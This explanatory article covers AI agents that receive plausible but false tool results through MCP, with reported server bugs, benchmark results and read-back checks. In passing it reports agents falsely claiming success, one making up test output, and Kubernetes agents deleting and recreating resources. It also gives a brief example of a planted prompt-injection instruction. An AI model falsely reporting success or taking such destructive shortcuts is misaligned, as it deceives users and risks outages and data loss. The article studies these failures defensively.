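# Plausible but wrong tool results and their effect on AI agents' decisions and code

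## How agents use tool results and what a silent error is

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool (such as a web search, a database query or a program that runs code), reads the output, called the tool result, and uses what it has read to choose its next step, until the task is done. The agent has some knowledge from training, but it relies on tool results for information such as today's prices, a company's sales data or the latest version of a software library. When a tool result is wrong, the error can end up in the agent's answer, its next action or the code it writes.

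Many tool failures are easy to notice because the tool times out or returns an error message. A failure is harder to notice when the call seems to have worked. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes such failures in web services, where the response is well formed and has status code 200, meaning success, but the number in it is wrong.

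### One turn of the loop

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for finding and calling tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. According to its announcement, MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

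In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent for a script that downloads a web page and gives up if the site doesn't respond within five seconds. The library's `fetch` function has a `timeout` parameter, but the agent has no information about what values it takes, so it queries a documentation tool.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the path of a tool call. The host is the application in which the model runs, such as a code editor. For each server, the host creates a client that maintains the connection to that server. The client first asks its server for a list of tools, with the name, description and expected inputs of each. The host combines these lists and shows them to the model. When the model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and arguments, the host intercepts it and passes it to the right client. The client sends the call to the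 server, the server runs the tool, and the host adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result before it writes anything else.

In this library `timeout` counts seconds. The documentation server has a faulty entry, and its result reads:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    {
      "type": "text",
      "text": "{\"parameter\": \"timeout\", \"type\": \"integer\", \"unit\": \"milliseconds\"}"
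    }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "parameter": "timeout",
    "type": "integer",
    "unit": "milliseconds"
  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The agent writes `fetch(url, timeout=5000)`. No step has produced an error, and the script behaves as the developer wanted when a site answers promptly. If a site never answers, though, the script waits 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

The same content appears twice in the message, once for the model and once for the surrounding application. According to Model Context Protocol's *Structured Output*, a page of the documentation for the Python kit, the model sees only the text in `content`, while `structuredContent` is for the application's code. So the model gets a short piece of text in which "milliseconds" looks as plausible as "seconds" would. The sample code in the architecture overview has three steps for this stage (find the client, call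 the tool, add the result to the conversation), and none of them compares the result with anything else.

### What the error flag and the output schema cover

Two parts of the message could make a reader think somebody has checked it. One is the error flag, `isError`. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's chapter on tool calls, defines two ways to report a failure. Protocol errors concern the request itself, such as a call to a tool that does not exist. Tool execution errors arise while the tool is working, and the server reports them inside an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a message that explains the problem. In the chapter's example, a travel tool rejects a departure date because it is in the past. Clients should pass such messages to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool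 execution errors*, an accepted change to the standard, reclassified errors about bad arguments as tool execution errors for the same reason.

The flag therefore depends on the server's own code running into a problem. According to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the TypeScript kit turns any exception that a tool's code throws into a result with `isError` set to true. If the code throws nothing and its programmer has not set the flag by hand, the call counts as a success. Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult*, in the Kotlin documentation, states that a missing flag means the call succeeded. The documentation server in the example looked up an entry, found one and returned it, so its code had no failure to report.

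The other part is the output schema, an optional description of the fields that a tool's structured results must contain and their types. If a tool has one, the Model Context Protocol specification requires the server to conform to it and recommends that the client check the results against it. The Python documentation gives an example of a fault that such a check catches. A weather tool's schema requires temperature, humidity and conditions, but the outside service behind the tool stops sending humidity. The kit detects the missing field and turns the call into an error, so the model receives that error and does not describe the weather from an incomplete record.

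But if the service had sent a humidity of 0.38 instead of 0.83, the record would still have passed, since both are numbers. A stricter schema would catch more errors, but not all of them. The author of the documentation tool could restrict `unit` to a list of permitted words, but the list would have to include both "seconds" and "milliseconds", so the wrong unit could still pass. The specification also advises clients to validate tool results before passing them to the model, but it gives no method for checking whether a well-formed value is true. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* studies faults in which the response is also internally consistent, so no check on the response alone can expose them. Finding them requires other evidence, such as a second source or the result of running the code against a site that does not answer.

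### Silent and explicit errors

An explicit error is a failure that the tool reports, such as a timeout or an error message. A silent error is a well-formed tool result that is reported as successful but is false. A false success is a silent error in which the tool reports an action, such as saving a file or sending a payment, that it did not perform.

Papers define silent errors slightly differently. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, calls a failure silent when the call appears successful but the information is incomplete, altered, ambiguous or otherwise insufficient for the task, and nobody tells the agent or the user. Its example is a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, after which the agent reports on "the records" as if it had them all. This definition is broader than one that requires a false result,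 because all 1,000 records may be correct. Both definitions apply when the tool presents those 1,000 records as the complete set. Silent errors also differ in what is wrong. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, draws on older work on data quality to distinguish near-duplicates (the wrong one of two similar items), changed attributes, shifted numbers and values that were once right but are now out of date.

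Explicit errors are more common than silent ones in public bug reports. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe et al., 2026) presents a fault profile built from such reports, and wrong or malformed content without an error message makes up 19.1% of it.

Not every silent error does harm, and Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, proposed a condition for the ones that do. Let $o$ be the output that the tool gave, $o^*$ the correct output, $d$ a measure of the distance between them, $\hat{y}$ the model's final answer and $s_{\text{task}}$ the score of that answer on the task. An error matters when the distance exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$ beyond which the task suffers:

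$$d(o, o^*) > \epsilon \implies s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o) < s_{\text{task}}(\hat{y} \mid o^*)$$

Their example is a household robot whose object detector mistakes a tomato for an apple. The mistake is critical if the task involves the tomato, but mislabelling a loaf of bread in the same picture would matter much less. Likewise, the wrong unit for `timeout` has no effect as long as every site answers immediately. The condition doesn't define $d$, and outside arithmetic it is hard to say what $d$ should be. For example, "seconds" and "milliseconds" differ by only a few letters as text but by a factor of a thousand as units. It is probably best to read the formula as a statement of which errors matter, not as something an agent could compute while it works.

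The same paper traces a bad output to three sources: the input $i$ that the model gave the tool, the context $c$ that was available, and the tool $t$ itself. If each is close enough to its ideal, the output is too:

$$d(i, i^*) < \epsilon_i \ \wedge\ d(c, c^*) < \epsilon_c \ \wedge\ d(t, t^*) < \epsilon_t \implies d(o, o^*) < \epsilon$$

An input error in the coding example would be a question about the wrong function. Malformed inputs usually trigger an error message, but a well-formed question about the wrong function gets a normal-looking answer. A context error would arise if the developer's project used an old version of the library and the tool had no information about that. The faulty entry in the server's index is an error of the tool itself. Sun and colleagues also write that the output is accurate only if all three conditions hold. This claim is stronger than the formula and seems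 too strong, because an agent that looks up the wrong version of a library will still get the right answer if the parameter is the same in both versions.

The source of an error determines the remedy. An input error calls for a better question, a gap in the context calls for more information, and a faulty tool needs to be fixed or replaced. An explicit error message often indicates which remedy is right. When the error is silent, the agent has to notice that something is wrong and work out where before it can choose. The paper lists some indirect clues, including contradictory results from two tools and different answers from the same tool on repeated trials. Repeated trials won't reveal the documentation server's error, because it will return "milliseconds" every time.

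### The broken calculator of 2024

Sun and colleagues also ran an early experiment to test whether models notice silent errors. They generated 300 equations, each with three random integers and two operations from addition, subtraction and multiplication, such as 9 × (20 + 7). The integers came from three ranges, the widest from −1,000 to 1,000. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Command-R, Command-R+ and Gemini-1.5. Each prompt gave the model an equation and a supposed calculator output, and asked it to answer with reference to that output.

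The calculator was broken in one of three ways. Where the right answer was 25, it might return 21 (one digit replaced), 205 (the magnitude changed, here by inserting a digit and in other cases by removing digits) or −25 (the sign flipped). With the broken calculator, accuracy fell by up to 47% from each model's best result without a calculator. The drop was steep for every kind of alteration, except that GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 held up against flipped signs. The models tended to copy the wrong number and make up a justification for it, instead of giving the answer they could have worked out alone.

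The researchers then added a warning that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers" and a request to verify the output. Another version of the prompt had a checklist for whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and all the digits were right. The table gives accuracy with the broken calculator when the researchers prompted for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | No warning | Disclaimer | Checklist |
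|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% | 80% |
| GPT-4 | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Command-R | 29% | 42% | 47% |
| Command-R+ | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 93% | 95% | 90% |

A two-sentence disclaimer raised GPT-3.5's score by 35 points and Command-R+'s by 24. The two strongest models had little room to improve. The checklist results call for some caution because the checklist's questions match the alterations the researchers made, and someone facing an unknown fault could not write such a well-matched list.

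In a follow-up, the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output, with 300 correct outputs mixed in among the 300 false ones. This was easier, and the larger models often rejected a wrong number even when they could not produce the right one. Once warned, the smaller models also became more likely to reject correct outputs. Rejections depended more on how different the number looked as a string of characters than on how far off it was in value. Models also caught errors more readily on problems they could solve unaided, which suggests that detection relied largely on the model having its own idea of the answer. A model may have one for a sum, but it has none for a parameter of a library that appeared after its training.

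The paper's second setting gives reason to doubt that a disclaimer is a general remedy. In it, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro judged the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner, whose mistakes arose naturally. When the models reasoned step by step, the disclaimer changed their F1 scores (out of 100, penalising both missed errors and false alarms) by at most two points, and not always upwards. Two years later, *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* found that an agent given a checklist prompt answered wrongly about as often as an unguarded agent, which was wrong 74.0% of the time.

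The calculator study also did not fully test agents, because the model received a single prompt that already contained the false output and could not make a second call to check it. Later experiments use newer models and real tool loops. Iannillo and colleagues placed a program between agents and live MCP servers to alter results before they reached the agents, a technique known as fault injection. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) tests data agents that can still check the underlying table after a tool returns a false result. Recent models also often adopt false results in such tests.

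### Invented facts and planted instructions

A false tool result is easily confused with two other problems. One is invention by the model, often called hallucination or fabrication. Suppose the documentation tool had timed out, and the agent had still told the developer that, according to the documentation, `timeout` takes milliseconds. The developer would end up with the same faulty script, but the false claim would have come from the model. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes agents that assert a specific result they never obtained, but it also uses "fabrication" for agents that accept faulty data on first contact without noticing the problem, so its terms do not separate the two. One can usually tell them apart by checking in a log of the run whether the false statement is in a tool result or first appears in the model's own text. The distinction matters in practice because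 training a model to stick closely to its sources should reduce invention, but it would not help when a source is wrong and might even make matters worse. Some cases are mixed, as when models in the calculator study copied a false number and then invented the arithmetic to support it.

The other problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for a model in data it reads. A documentation page might contain a line telling any AI that reads it to send the project's passwords to some address. Agentic AI Wiki's *MCP* points out that the protocol standardises the channel but not trust, so anything a connected server returns could carry such instructions. An injection succeeds when the model obeys text it should have treated only as data. A false result contains no instruction. The agent treats it as data, believes it and carries on with the user's task, which is how it is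 supposed to use a tool. A filter that searches tool results for suspicious commands may stop the line about passwords, but it would not flag the word "milliseconds" in a false result.

Prompt injection is always deliberate, but a false result can also be accidental. Iannillo and colleagues study only everyday production problems, such as misconfiguration and temporary outages, and exclude attackers. However, a dishonest operator could return exactly the same message as the faulty index in the example, and an agent that had only the message could not tell the two cases apart.

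## Silent errors reported in public MCP servers

In *How a subtle MCP server bug almost cost me $230 a month*, Traub, who works for Amazon Web Services, describes an accidental silent error in routine office work. Traub had built an agent to sort tasks in a project management tool. It used an MCP server to add context, draft comments and move items. The updates were simple but took suspiciously long.

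### An update that changed nothing

The agent called the server's `update_task` tool with a `custom_fields` parameter, which held new values for fields that users define for their own tasks. The server returned a success message, but the fields kept their old values. The agent sent the update again in a different format, then tried a third time. Both times the server returned a success message and the fields didn't change.

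To find the cause, the agent checked its access permissions and then bypassed the MCP server by sending a web request directly with the command-line program `curl`. The direct request worked, so the fault had to be in the MCP tool. After more trial and error, the agent found that only a different tool on the same server, `create_batch_request`, could change custom fields. The schema of `update_task`, which lists the inputs the tool accepts, had no `custom_fields` parameter. The server silently discarded the parameter, updated whatever else the call contained and reported success. The message was true in the narrow sense that the server had processed every parameter it recognized, but the custom fields the user wanted to update had not changed.

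Traub's logs recorded 16 failed attempts across 7 tasks. Each new instance of the agent started from scratch and repeated the same cycle, because no error message pointed it to the other tool. Traub argues that a crash would have wasted fewer attempts, since the agent would have switched tools after the first one.

The post estimates that each failed attempt wastes about 93,000 tokens (the units of text by which model providers charge). At $5 per million tokens, that comes to $0.47 per attempt, or $1.08 per task with an average of 2.3 failed attempts. Ten tasks a day over 22 working days would cost one person $238 a month and a team of five $14,280 a year. These monthly and yearly figures are projections that assume every task needs a custom-field update and nobody ever tells the agent about the workaround. By the same arithmetic, the 16 attempts in the logs cost about $7.44 in total. The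 post also describes the 93,000 tokens inconsistently, once as the amount used by a failed attempt and once as the amount used by the whole detour on a task. If it is the amount for the whole detour, the monthly figure for one person falls to about $102.

If the agent had not looked at the fields again, it would have finished sooner and told Traub that the tasks were up to date, which matters more than the money.

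Web services often ignore parameters they do not recognise. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent an undeclared parameter to five commercial services, and four of them ignored it and returned normal results. They also found that some services discarded a supported parameter because its value had the wrong format. The table shows four searches for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees, all of which reported success.

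| Seniority | Number of employees | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

The service expects a comma in the company-size range. With a hyphen, it returned the same number of people as with no size filter, so it must have dropped the filter. The empty result for `vice_president` might make a careful reader suspicious, but the list of 160,884 people looks like a good answer, although most of them work at companies of the wrong size.

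Li and colleagues then sent deliberately altered values to services from 27 vendors. All 111 invalid calls produced an error when the schema specified the permitted values in a form that software can check, but 44 of 61 calls failed silently when only the written description specified them. One intermediary, which checks requests against the schema before passing them on, produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the contrast is less surprising than it looks. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the company that runs the intermediary. Still, they agree with Traub that a server should reject any input it cannot handle, or at least warn about it. Traub estimates that this one check would have prevented every failed attempt in the logs.

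### Misleading errors and hidden damage

In other reported cases, the client learns that a tool failed but gets a false reason. Areo-Joe, in *Missing or wrong structuredContent blocks tools from reporting error*, traced one such fault to the TypeScript kit for building MCP servers. A tool with an output schema normally has to return structured content, but a tool that fails may have only an error message to return. The kit checked the structured content first and threw its own error when that content was missing or wrong, so the tool's message never reached the client. Ferreira, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of MCP*, cites another report about the same kit, in which an error about structured content, with the code −32602 (invalid parameters), replaced the real exception.

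If an agent reads "invalid parameters" when the real problem is a database outage, it has reason to change its arguments and try again, although it should wait or tell the user. This is not a silent error, because the agent knows that the call failed, but the false reason can still mislead it. Agents may already tend to assume that their parameters are at fault. Iannillo and colleagues read one model's reasoning after failed calls and found that it typically guessed at a parameter or format problem. It never worked out whether the fault was permanent in the examples they examined.

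Even an accurate error message can mislead an agent. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents that could use only MCP tools encountered expired login credentials. They recovered in 45% of cases when the suggested fix in the error message was a terminal command, which they couldn't run, and in 84% when the message named the server's login tool instead.

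A tool call can also return an error after the tool has done its work. *Clarify and improve behavior when tool output fails schema validation* (dgenio) describes this problem in MCP's Python SDK, which checks a tool's output only after the tool has run. If the output fails the check, the client receives an error, but the tool may already have written to a database or called an outside service. An agent that assumes the call failed and repeats it could place the same order twice.

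A success message can also be true but leave out serious damage. Naveen reported such a case to Atlassian, which makes the project tracker Jira, in *Jira issue Description updates via MCP overwrite full payload and delete attachments*. A user asks an agent to correct a typo in a Jira issue's description. The update through Atlassian's MCP server overwrites the whole description, strips its formatting and images, and deletes every file attached to the issue. The issue's history does not record the deletion. Users may be able to recover the old description from that history, but not the files.

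Sometimes the server works correctly but the application loses the data. The specification lets a server put its data only in the structured part of a message. When this happens in the code editor Cursor, the model gets an empty result and no error, according to the user report *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*. The model could easily conclude that a search found nothing.

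### How common silent errors are

Iannillo and colleagues studied how often such faults appear in public bug reports. In September 2025 they collected 1,774 MCP server repositories from two directories and took up to 200 recent issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each repository. After they removed duplicates, build problems and non-English threads, 57,240 discussion threads remained. GPT-4o sorted these by the type and duration of the failure. Two researchers labelled a sample of 117 threads by hand, and agreement on the type was high (Cohen's kappa 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

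Most of the threads, 42,411, described no failure of a tool call. The other 14,829 break down as follows.

| Failure type | What the agent receives | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message in place of a result | 10,393 | 70.1% |
| Incorrect output | A well-formed result with the wrong content | 1,939 | 13.1% |
| Silent drop | No answer at all | 1,217 | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A result that violates the schema | 584 | 3.9% |
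| Uncertain | Unclear from the thread | 261 | 1.8% |
| Delayed response | A result that arrives late | 233 | 1.6% |
| Minor mistake | A well-formed result with a small deviation | 202 | 1.4% |

In a silent drop the call hangs, so it does not count as a silent error here. Incorrect outputs and minor mistakes are the closest match to silent errors, and together they account for 2,141 of the 14,829 threads, or about 14%. The 19.1% in the researchers' fault profile is higher mainly because it includes invalid outputs, which a schema check can catch. About nine in ten of the incorrect outputs were permanent, so calling the tool again would not have helped. The classification has no separate category for false successes, and it is unclear how many of the threads resemble Traub's case.

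The 14% is a share of reports, not of tool calls, and it may well underestimate the share of faults that are silent. An explicit error interrupts the work and gives the user a message to paste into a bug report. With a silent error, someone has to notice that a plausible result is false and trace it to the server before they can report it. Traub investigated because the updates were slow, and there would have been no delay to notice if the agent had accepted the first success message.

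Permanent faults are also easier to report than occasional ones, because a maintainer can reproduce them. Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, removed 309 of 3,591 bug reports from their study because projects had closed them as stale, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. This rule is sensible for a catalogue of confirmed faults, but it would exclude bugs such as a wrong value that appears only occasionally.

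Taraghi and colleagues also surveyed people who develop MCP servers. Two thirds had encountered faults in how tool responses were handled, a larger share than for any other fault in the survey. This category is broader than silent errors, and the recommended remedies range from size limits to better parsing, but the survey shows that developers are familiar with problems that follow an apparently successful call. A different fault ranked highest for each of prevalence, severity and repair effort, and the researchers advise against setting priorities by the number of issues alone.

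A deliberate search can find errors that nobody has reported. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* compared the documentation, websites and programming interfaces of 15 scientific tools, most of them biology databases, and turned each suspected mismatch into test queries for an agent. Two of the researchers reviewed 198 test cases by hand and confirmed 91 silent failures. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' programming interfaces and 25 in the wrappers, the code that connects those interfaces to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. The study defines silent failures broadly. Its queries also targeted suspected weaknesses, so 91 out of 198 is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

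Software that relies on the error flag will miss some failures that are obvious from the text. In Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era*, a testing program examined 1,470 MCP servers and called the tools it could reach. It collected 5,983 results with no error flag, and GPT-4.1 judged that the text of 3,536 of them (59%) described an error. One web search tool returned only "error: job". A model can often recognise such a result as a failure, so it is less dangerous than a plausible falsehood, but a monitoring program that counts flags would record it as a success. The percentage may be higher than in normal use because many popular servers require a login, which limited what the program could test.

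### Injecting the reported faults into working agents

Iannillo and colleagues used the bug reports to design a fault-injection experiment. Their program, MCP-Injector, can replace a tool result with an error, delay it, withhold it or change its content. It selects these faults in proportion to how often each type appears in the bug reports.

The researchers created 25 tasks, each for a different live server. They ran them with two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and the larger gpt-oss-120B, and with three agent frameworks, the software that manages the loop of model and tools. They tested each combination without MCP-Injector, with MCP-Injector passing everything through unchanged, and with MCP-Injector introducing faults. They repeated each test three times, for a total of 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults. GPT-4o mini graded the results.

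With faults, the average task completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Unfinished runs counted as zero, but they account for little of the fall. The score still dropped by 57% among runs that finished both with and without faults.

The larger model had no detectable advantage. It did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller model (p = 0.96), and it finished 91.1% of its runs under faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model. The estimates are uncertain enough that model size could still have a modest effect in either direction. Both models also come from the same family, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The choice of framework may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost a little under one point less than the others, but the difference was only borderline significant. They also made fewer tool calls than agents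 in the worst-affected framework, so they encountered fewer faults.

This experiment does not measure the effect of silent errors alone. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the injected faults, silent changes to content 19.1%, and delays and hangs the rest. Most of the faults were also permanent, meaning that once MCP-Injector drew one, it applied it to every later call to any tool. An agent that drew a permanent explicit error therefore had no working tools for the entire run. Much of the fall from 8.08 to 3.23 probably reflects how these agents cope without tools rather than how often they believe false results.

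The paper's appendices report the number of faulty calls, but not scores by type of fault. Runs with a permanent incorrect output averaged 7.5 faulty calls, against 4.2 for runs with a permanent explicit error, and the gap appeared in all three frameworks. Agents apparently gave up sooner when a tool returned an explicit error. The counts don't show whether they kept calling tools after incorrect outputs because they hadn't noticed the problem or because they had noticed and were looking for a way around it.

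The injected falsehoods were also cruder than Traub's success message. To produce an incorrect output, MCP-Injector gave each word a 35% chance of being replaced with a random value of the same type. A result with about a third of its words randomized would often look damaged. MCP-Injector did not imitate truncated or partly missing results, and it had no special fault for a write that never happened. Experiments that inject plausible silent errors and explicit errors separately are a better test of how often agents notice each.

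### Reading the state back after a write

The standard remedy for a false success is a read-back check. After every call that is supposed to change something, the agent or the program around it reads the record again and compares it with the intended result. Traub recommends this check to anyone who builds agents.

The blog essay *When Tools Lie* argues that ordinary code should do the checking and that the model should not see a success message until the check has passed. A model that reads `success: true` has no other evidence, so an instruction to be sceptical gives it nothing to be sceptical with. A simplified check for Traub's case could look like this:

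```python
before = get_task(task_id)
update_task(task_id, custom_fields={"priority": "high"})
after = get_task(task_id)

expected = copy(before)
expected.custom_fields["priority"] = "high"

if after != expected:
    report_mismatch(expected, after)
```

The check would have exposed the dropped parameter after one attempt. It compares the whole record, though a real version would have to ignore values such as the time of the last change. With the Jira bug, a check of the description alone might find the typo corrected and pass, but comparing the attachments too would show that the files were gone.

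Delayed updates can make a read-back misleading. Many services keep several copies of their data, and a write may reach one copy before the others. If the agent reads an outdated copy, it gets the old value and may conclude that the write failed. *When Tools Lie* describes an agent that then writes again, which is harmless when setting a priority to "high" but harmful when issuing a refund. Other services queue a request and confirm only that they have accepted it, so an immediate read can't show whether the action will happen.

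A check for such services should therefore repeat the read for a limited time before it reports a mismatch. It should not automatically repeat the write. Ferreira advises against automatically retrying calls that change data unless the request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service recognise a duplicate. If the state is still unclear when the time runs out, the program can report the action as unconfirmed and let the user decide what to do.

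A read-back can also pass when it should fail, because the read goes through the same faulty layer as the write. If an MCP server stores a change in its own temporary memory but never sends it to the underlying service, a later read from that memory will show the new value. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user report about a coding tool, describes a similar failure that did not involve MCP. The agent reported that it had implemented and verified several new files and that the tests had passed, but a separate check of the disk found none of the files. The agent later said it had treated a shadow copy of the file system as the real one and had made up test output, although an agent's account of its own mistake is not strong evidence of the cause.

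The remedy is to check the result using evidence that does not pass through the layer in doubt. Traub's agent bypassed the MCP server by sending a `curl` request directly to the project management service, though the check still relied on that service. Independent evidence matters even more if the server's operator is dishonest and can falsify both the result of a write and the read used to check it. Such evidence is unavailable for some actions. For example, an email provider may accept a message that the recipient's spam filter then discards, and the sender cannot inspect the recipient's mailbox.

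Even an accurate report of the final state can miss damage done along the way. The Agentic AI Foundation reports tests on Kubernetes, a system that runs and manages software across many machines. When Kubernetes rejected an update, some agents deleted the resource and created a new one with the desired settings. The final configuration was correct, but on a live system the deletion could have caused an outage and lost data. The testers found the problem because their program also checked which tools the agents had called.

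The check also needs the right expected result. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) describes tests in which agents wrote code to handle orders, stock and staff in a business management system. The agents almost always reported success, even when a comparison of the database with the correct end state showed that they had failed. In one task, an agent that was supposed to buy only from American vendors chose companies with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names. Reading the orders back would have confirmed that they existed, but to confirm that the vendors were American, the check would have had to look up each vendor's country.

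An agent can confirm an action by reading back its result only if the action leaves a state to inspect. A tool that only returns information, such as a search result or a price, changes nothing that the agent could read back.

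## False results from web search, a sub-agent and a code executor

An agent can check a search result, a summary or a calculation only by comparing it with other evidence, because there is no saved state to read back. That evidence may be no more than what the model learned in training. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how well agents make this comparison. They gave 14 language models three tools, changed only the part of each result that decided the answer, and counted how often the false content reached the user. Most of the models are small or medium-sized, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.7-flash and several open-weight models.

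### How the researchers altered the results

The web search task uses 418 factual questions from FreshQA, a question set that labels each answer by how often it changes (never, slowly or fast). The agent writes its own queries, and a commercial search service returns up to five results for each. Before the agent sees them, another model rewrites the relevant passages to support a false answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible false answer is the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. One of two implausible versions uses the answer to an unrelated question, here the number 11, and the other uses an invented name, Teslan Fengrave. The rewriting removes the right answer from all the results, so the results never contradict each other.

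The second tool is a sub-agent, a separate model that the main agent can give part of its work to. The user asks for summaries of three documents from a pool of 45 scientific papers and nineteenth-century novels. The sub-agent returns only a five-sentence summary of each document. In one false version, the researchers replaced a main claim. For example, in the false summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, the Transformer relies on convolution instead of attention. In the other version, they kept every true claim and added a false one.

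The code executor runs Python programs that the agent writes. Each of its 300 problems is a single operation, such as a multiplication or a logarithm, and the agent must give the answer to three decimal places. The program runs normally, but the researchers replace every number $o$ in its output with a false number $o'$:

$$o' = s \, r^{d} \, o, \qquad r = 1 + \frac{p}{100}$$

The value of $p$ sets the size of the error. It lies between 1 and 100 for plausible errors and between 101 and 10,000 for large ones. The researchers drew $p$ on a logarithmic scale, so half of the plausible errors change the size of the number by less than about 10%. The error multiplies the number by $r$ if $d$ is +1 and divides it by $r$ if $d$ is −1. The number keeps its sign if $s$ is +1 and changes sign if $s$ is −1.

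In one problem, the agent has to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. If $p$ is 20, then $r$ is 1.2. With $d = +1$ and $s = +1$, the agent reads 7.047 × 1.2 = 8.456. With $d = -1$ it reads 5.872, and with $d = +1$ and a flipped sign it reads −8.456. With a large error of $p = 900$, it would read 70.468. A rough estimate is enough to reject all of these, because 2.5 to the seventh power is about 610 and 2.5 to the eighth is about 1,526, so the answer must lie between 7 and 8.

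Repeating a call does not help with any of the three tools. New searches also return rewritten results, the sub-agent sends the same summary again, and the executor multiplies its output by the same factor every time the agent runs code for a given problem. An agent could still expose the faulty executor by printing a number it already knows. With a factor of 1.2, a program that prints 2 would return 2.4.

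### Adoption and override rates

The adoption rate is the share of runs with a planted false result in which the agent's final answer contains the falsehood. A high rate is not necessarily a fault, because agents have tools to go beyond what the model knows. Yang and colleagues therefore also gave each model every item three times without the tool. If the model was right at least twice, they counted the item as one it could answer alone. The override rate is the adoption rate on those items. For example, GPT-5.4-nano got 93.6% of the calculations right without the executor. When the executor returned a plausible false number for a problem the model could solve alone, the model gave that number as its answer in 60.2% of runs.

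The table shows averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | False content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | Main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | False claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor | Plausible error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
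| Code executor | Large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Implausible search results did much less damage than plausible ones, but agents adopted invented values about three times as often as answers to unrelated questions. Agents may be better at checking whether a value is the right kind of thing than whether it exists. They also passed on about a quarter of the large numerical errors, which is surprisingly many given that each number was at least twice the true one or less than half of it.

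Agents adopted plausible errors much less often when the error changed the number's sign (14.7%) than when it kept the sign (56.3%). Adoption also varied by type of calculation, from 13.0% for addition to 57.1% for logarithms. The executor figures may be slightly low because they count runs in which the agent never called the tool as runs without adoption.

No model resisted plausible errors from all three tools. Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted only 4.9% of the false calculations but 67.7% of the false search results. Gemini-3.7-flash adopted the smallest share of false search results, at 41.1%, and GPT-5.4-nano the largest, at 83.4%. Step-by-step reasoning helped the two Qwen models that the researchers tested with and without it. For the larger one, it cut adoption of false search results from 75.7% to 57.7% and of false executor results from 37.9% to 19.2%.

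Larger models generally adopted fewer false results, but with the code executor GPT-OSS-120B had a slightly higher rate than GPT-OSS-20B (58.0% against 54.6%). *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) reports a sharper exception among very small models. Its agents classify items in a network and can consult a separate prediction program. Agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters both agreed with that program at least 96% of the time, but the larger agent lost more by doing so because it had better alternatives that it didn't use.

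Yang and colleagues also ran a smaller search test on four leading models, with 90 questions and one run per question in each condition. The override rates below are based on a single correct answer per question without the tool, so they are not strictly comparable with the main results.

| Model | Correct without search | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 73.3% | 52.0% | 36.5% |
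| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.9% | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.6% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.0% | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These four models did better than the average of the 14, but not better than the best of them. The sample is too small to rank them. For example, the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%.

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment on newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. The nearest evidence is a small test of Claude Opus 5 in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). The model had to report the colour code of a made-up item, and in one version it repeated a false code planted in a tool result in 57 of 60 runs. However, it could not have known the right code, so the test gives an adoption rate but not an override rate, which would require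 a false result that contradicts something the model knows.

### Is it wrong to trust a search tool?

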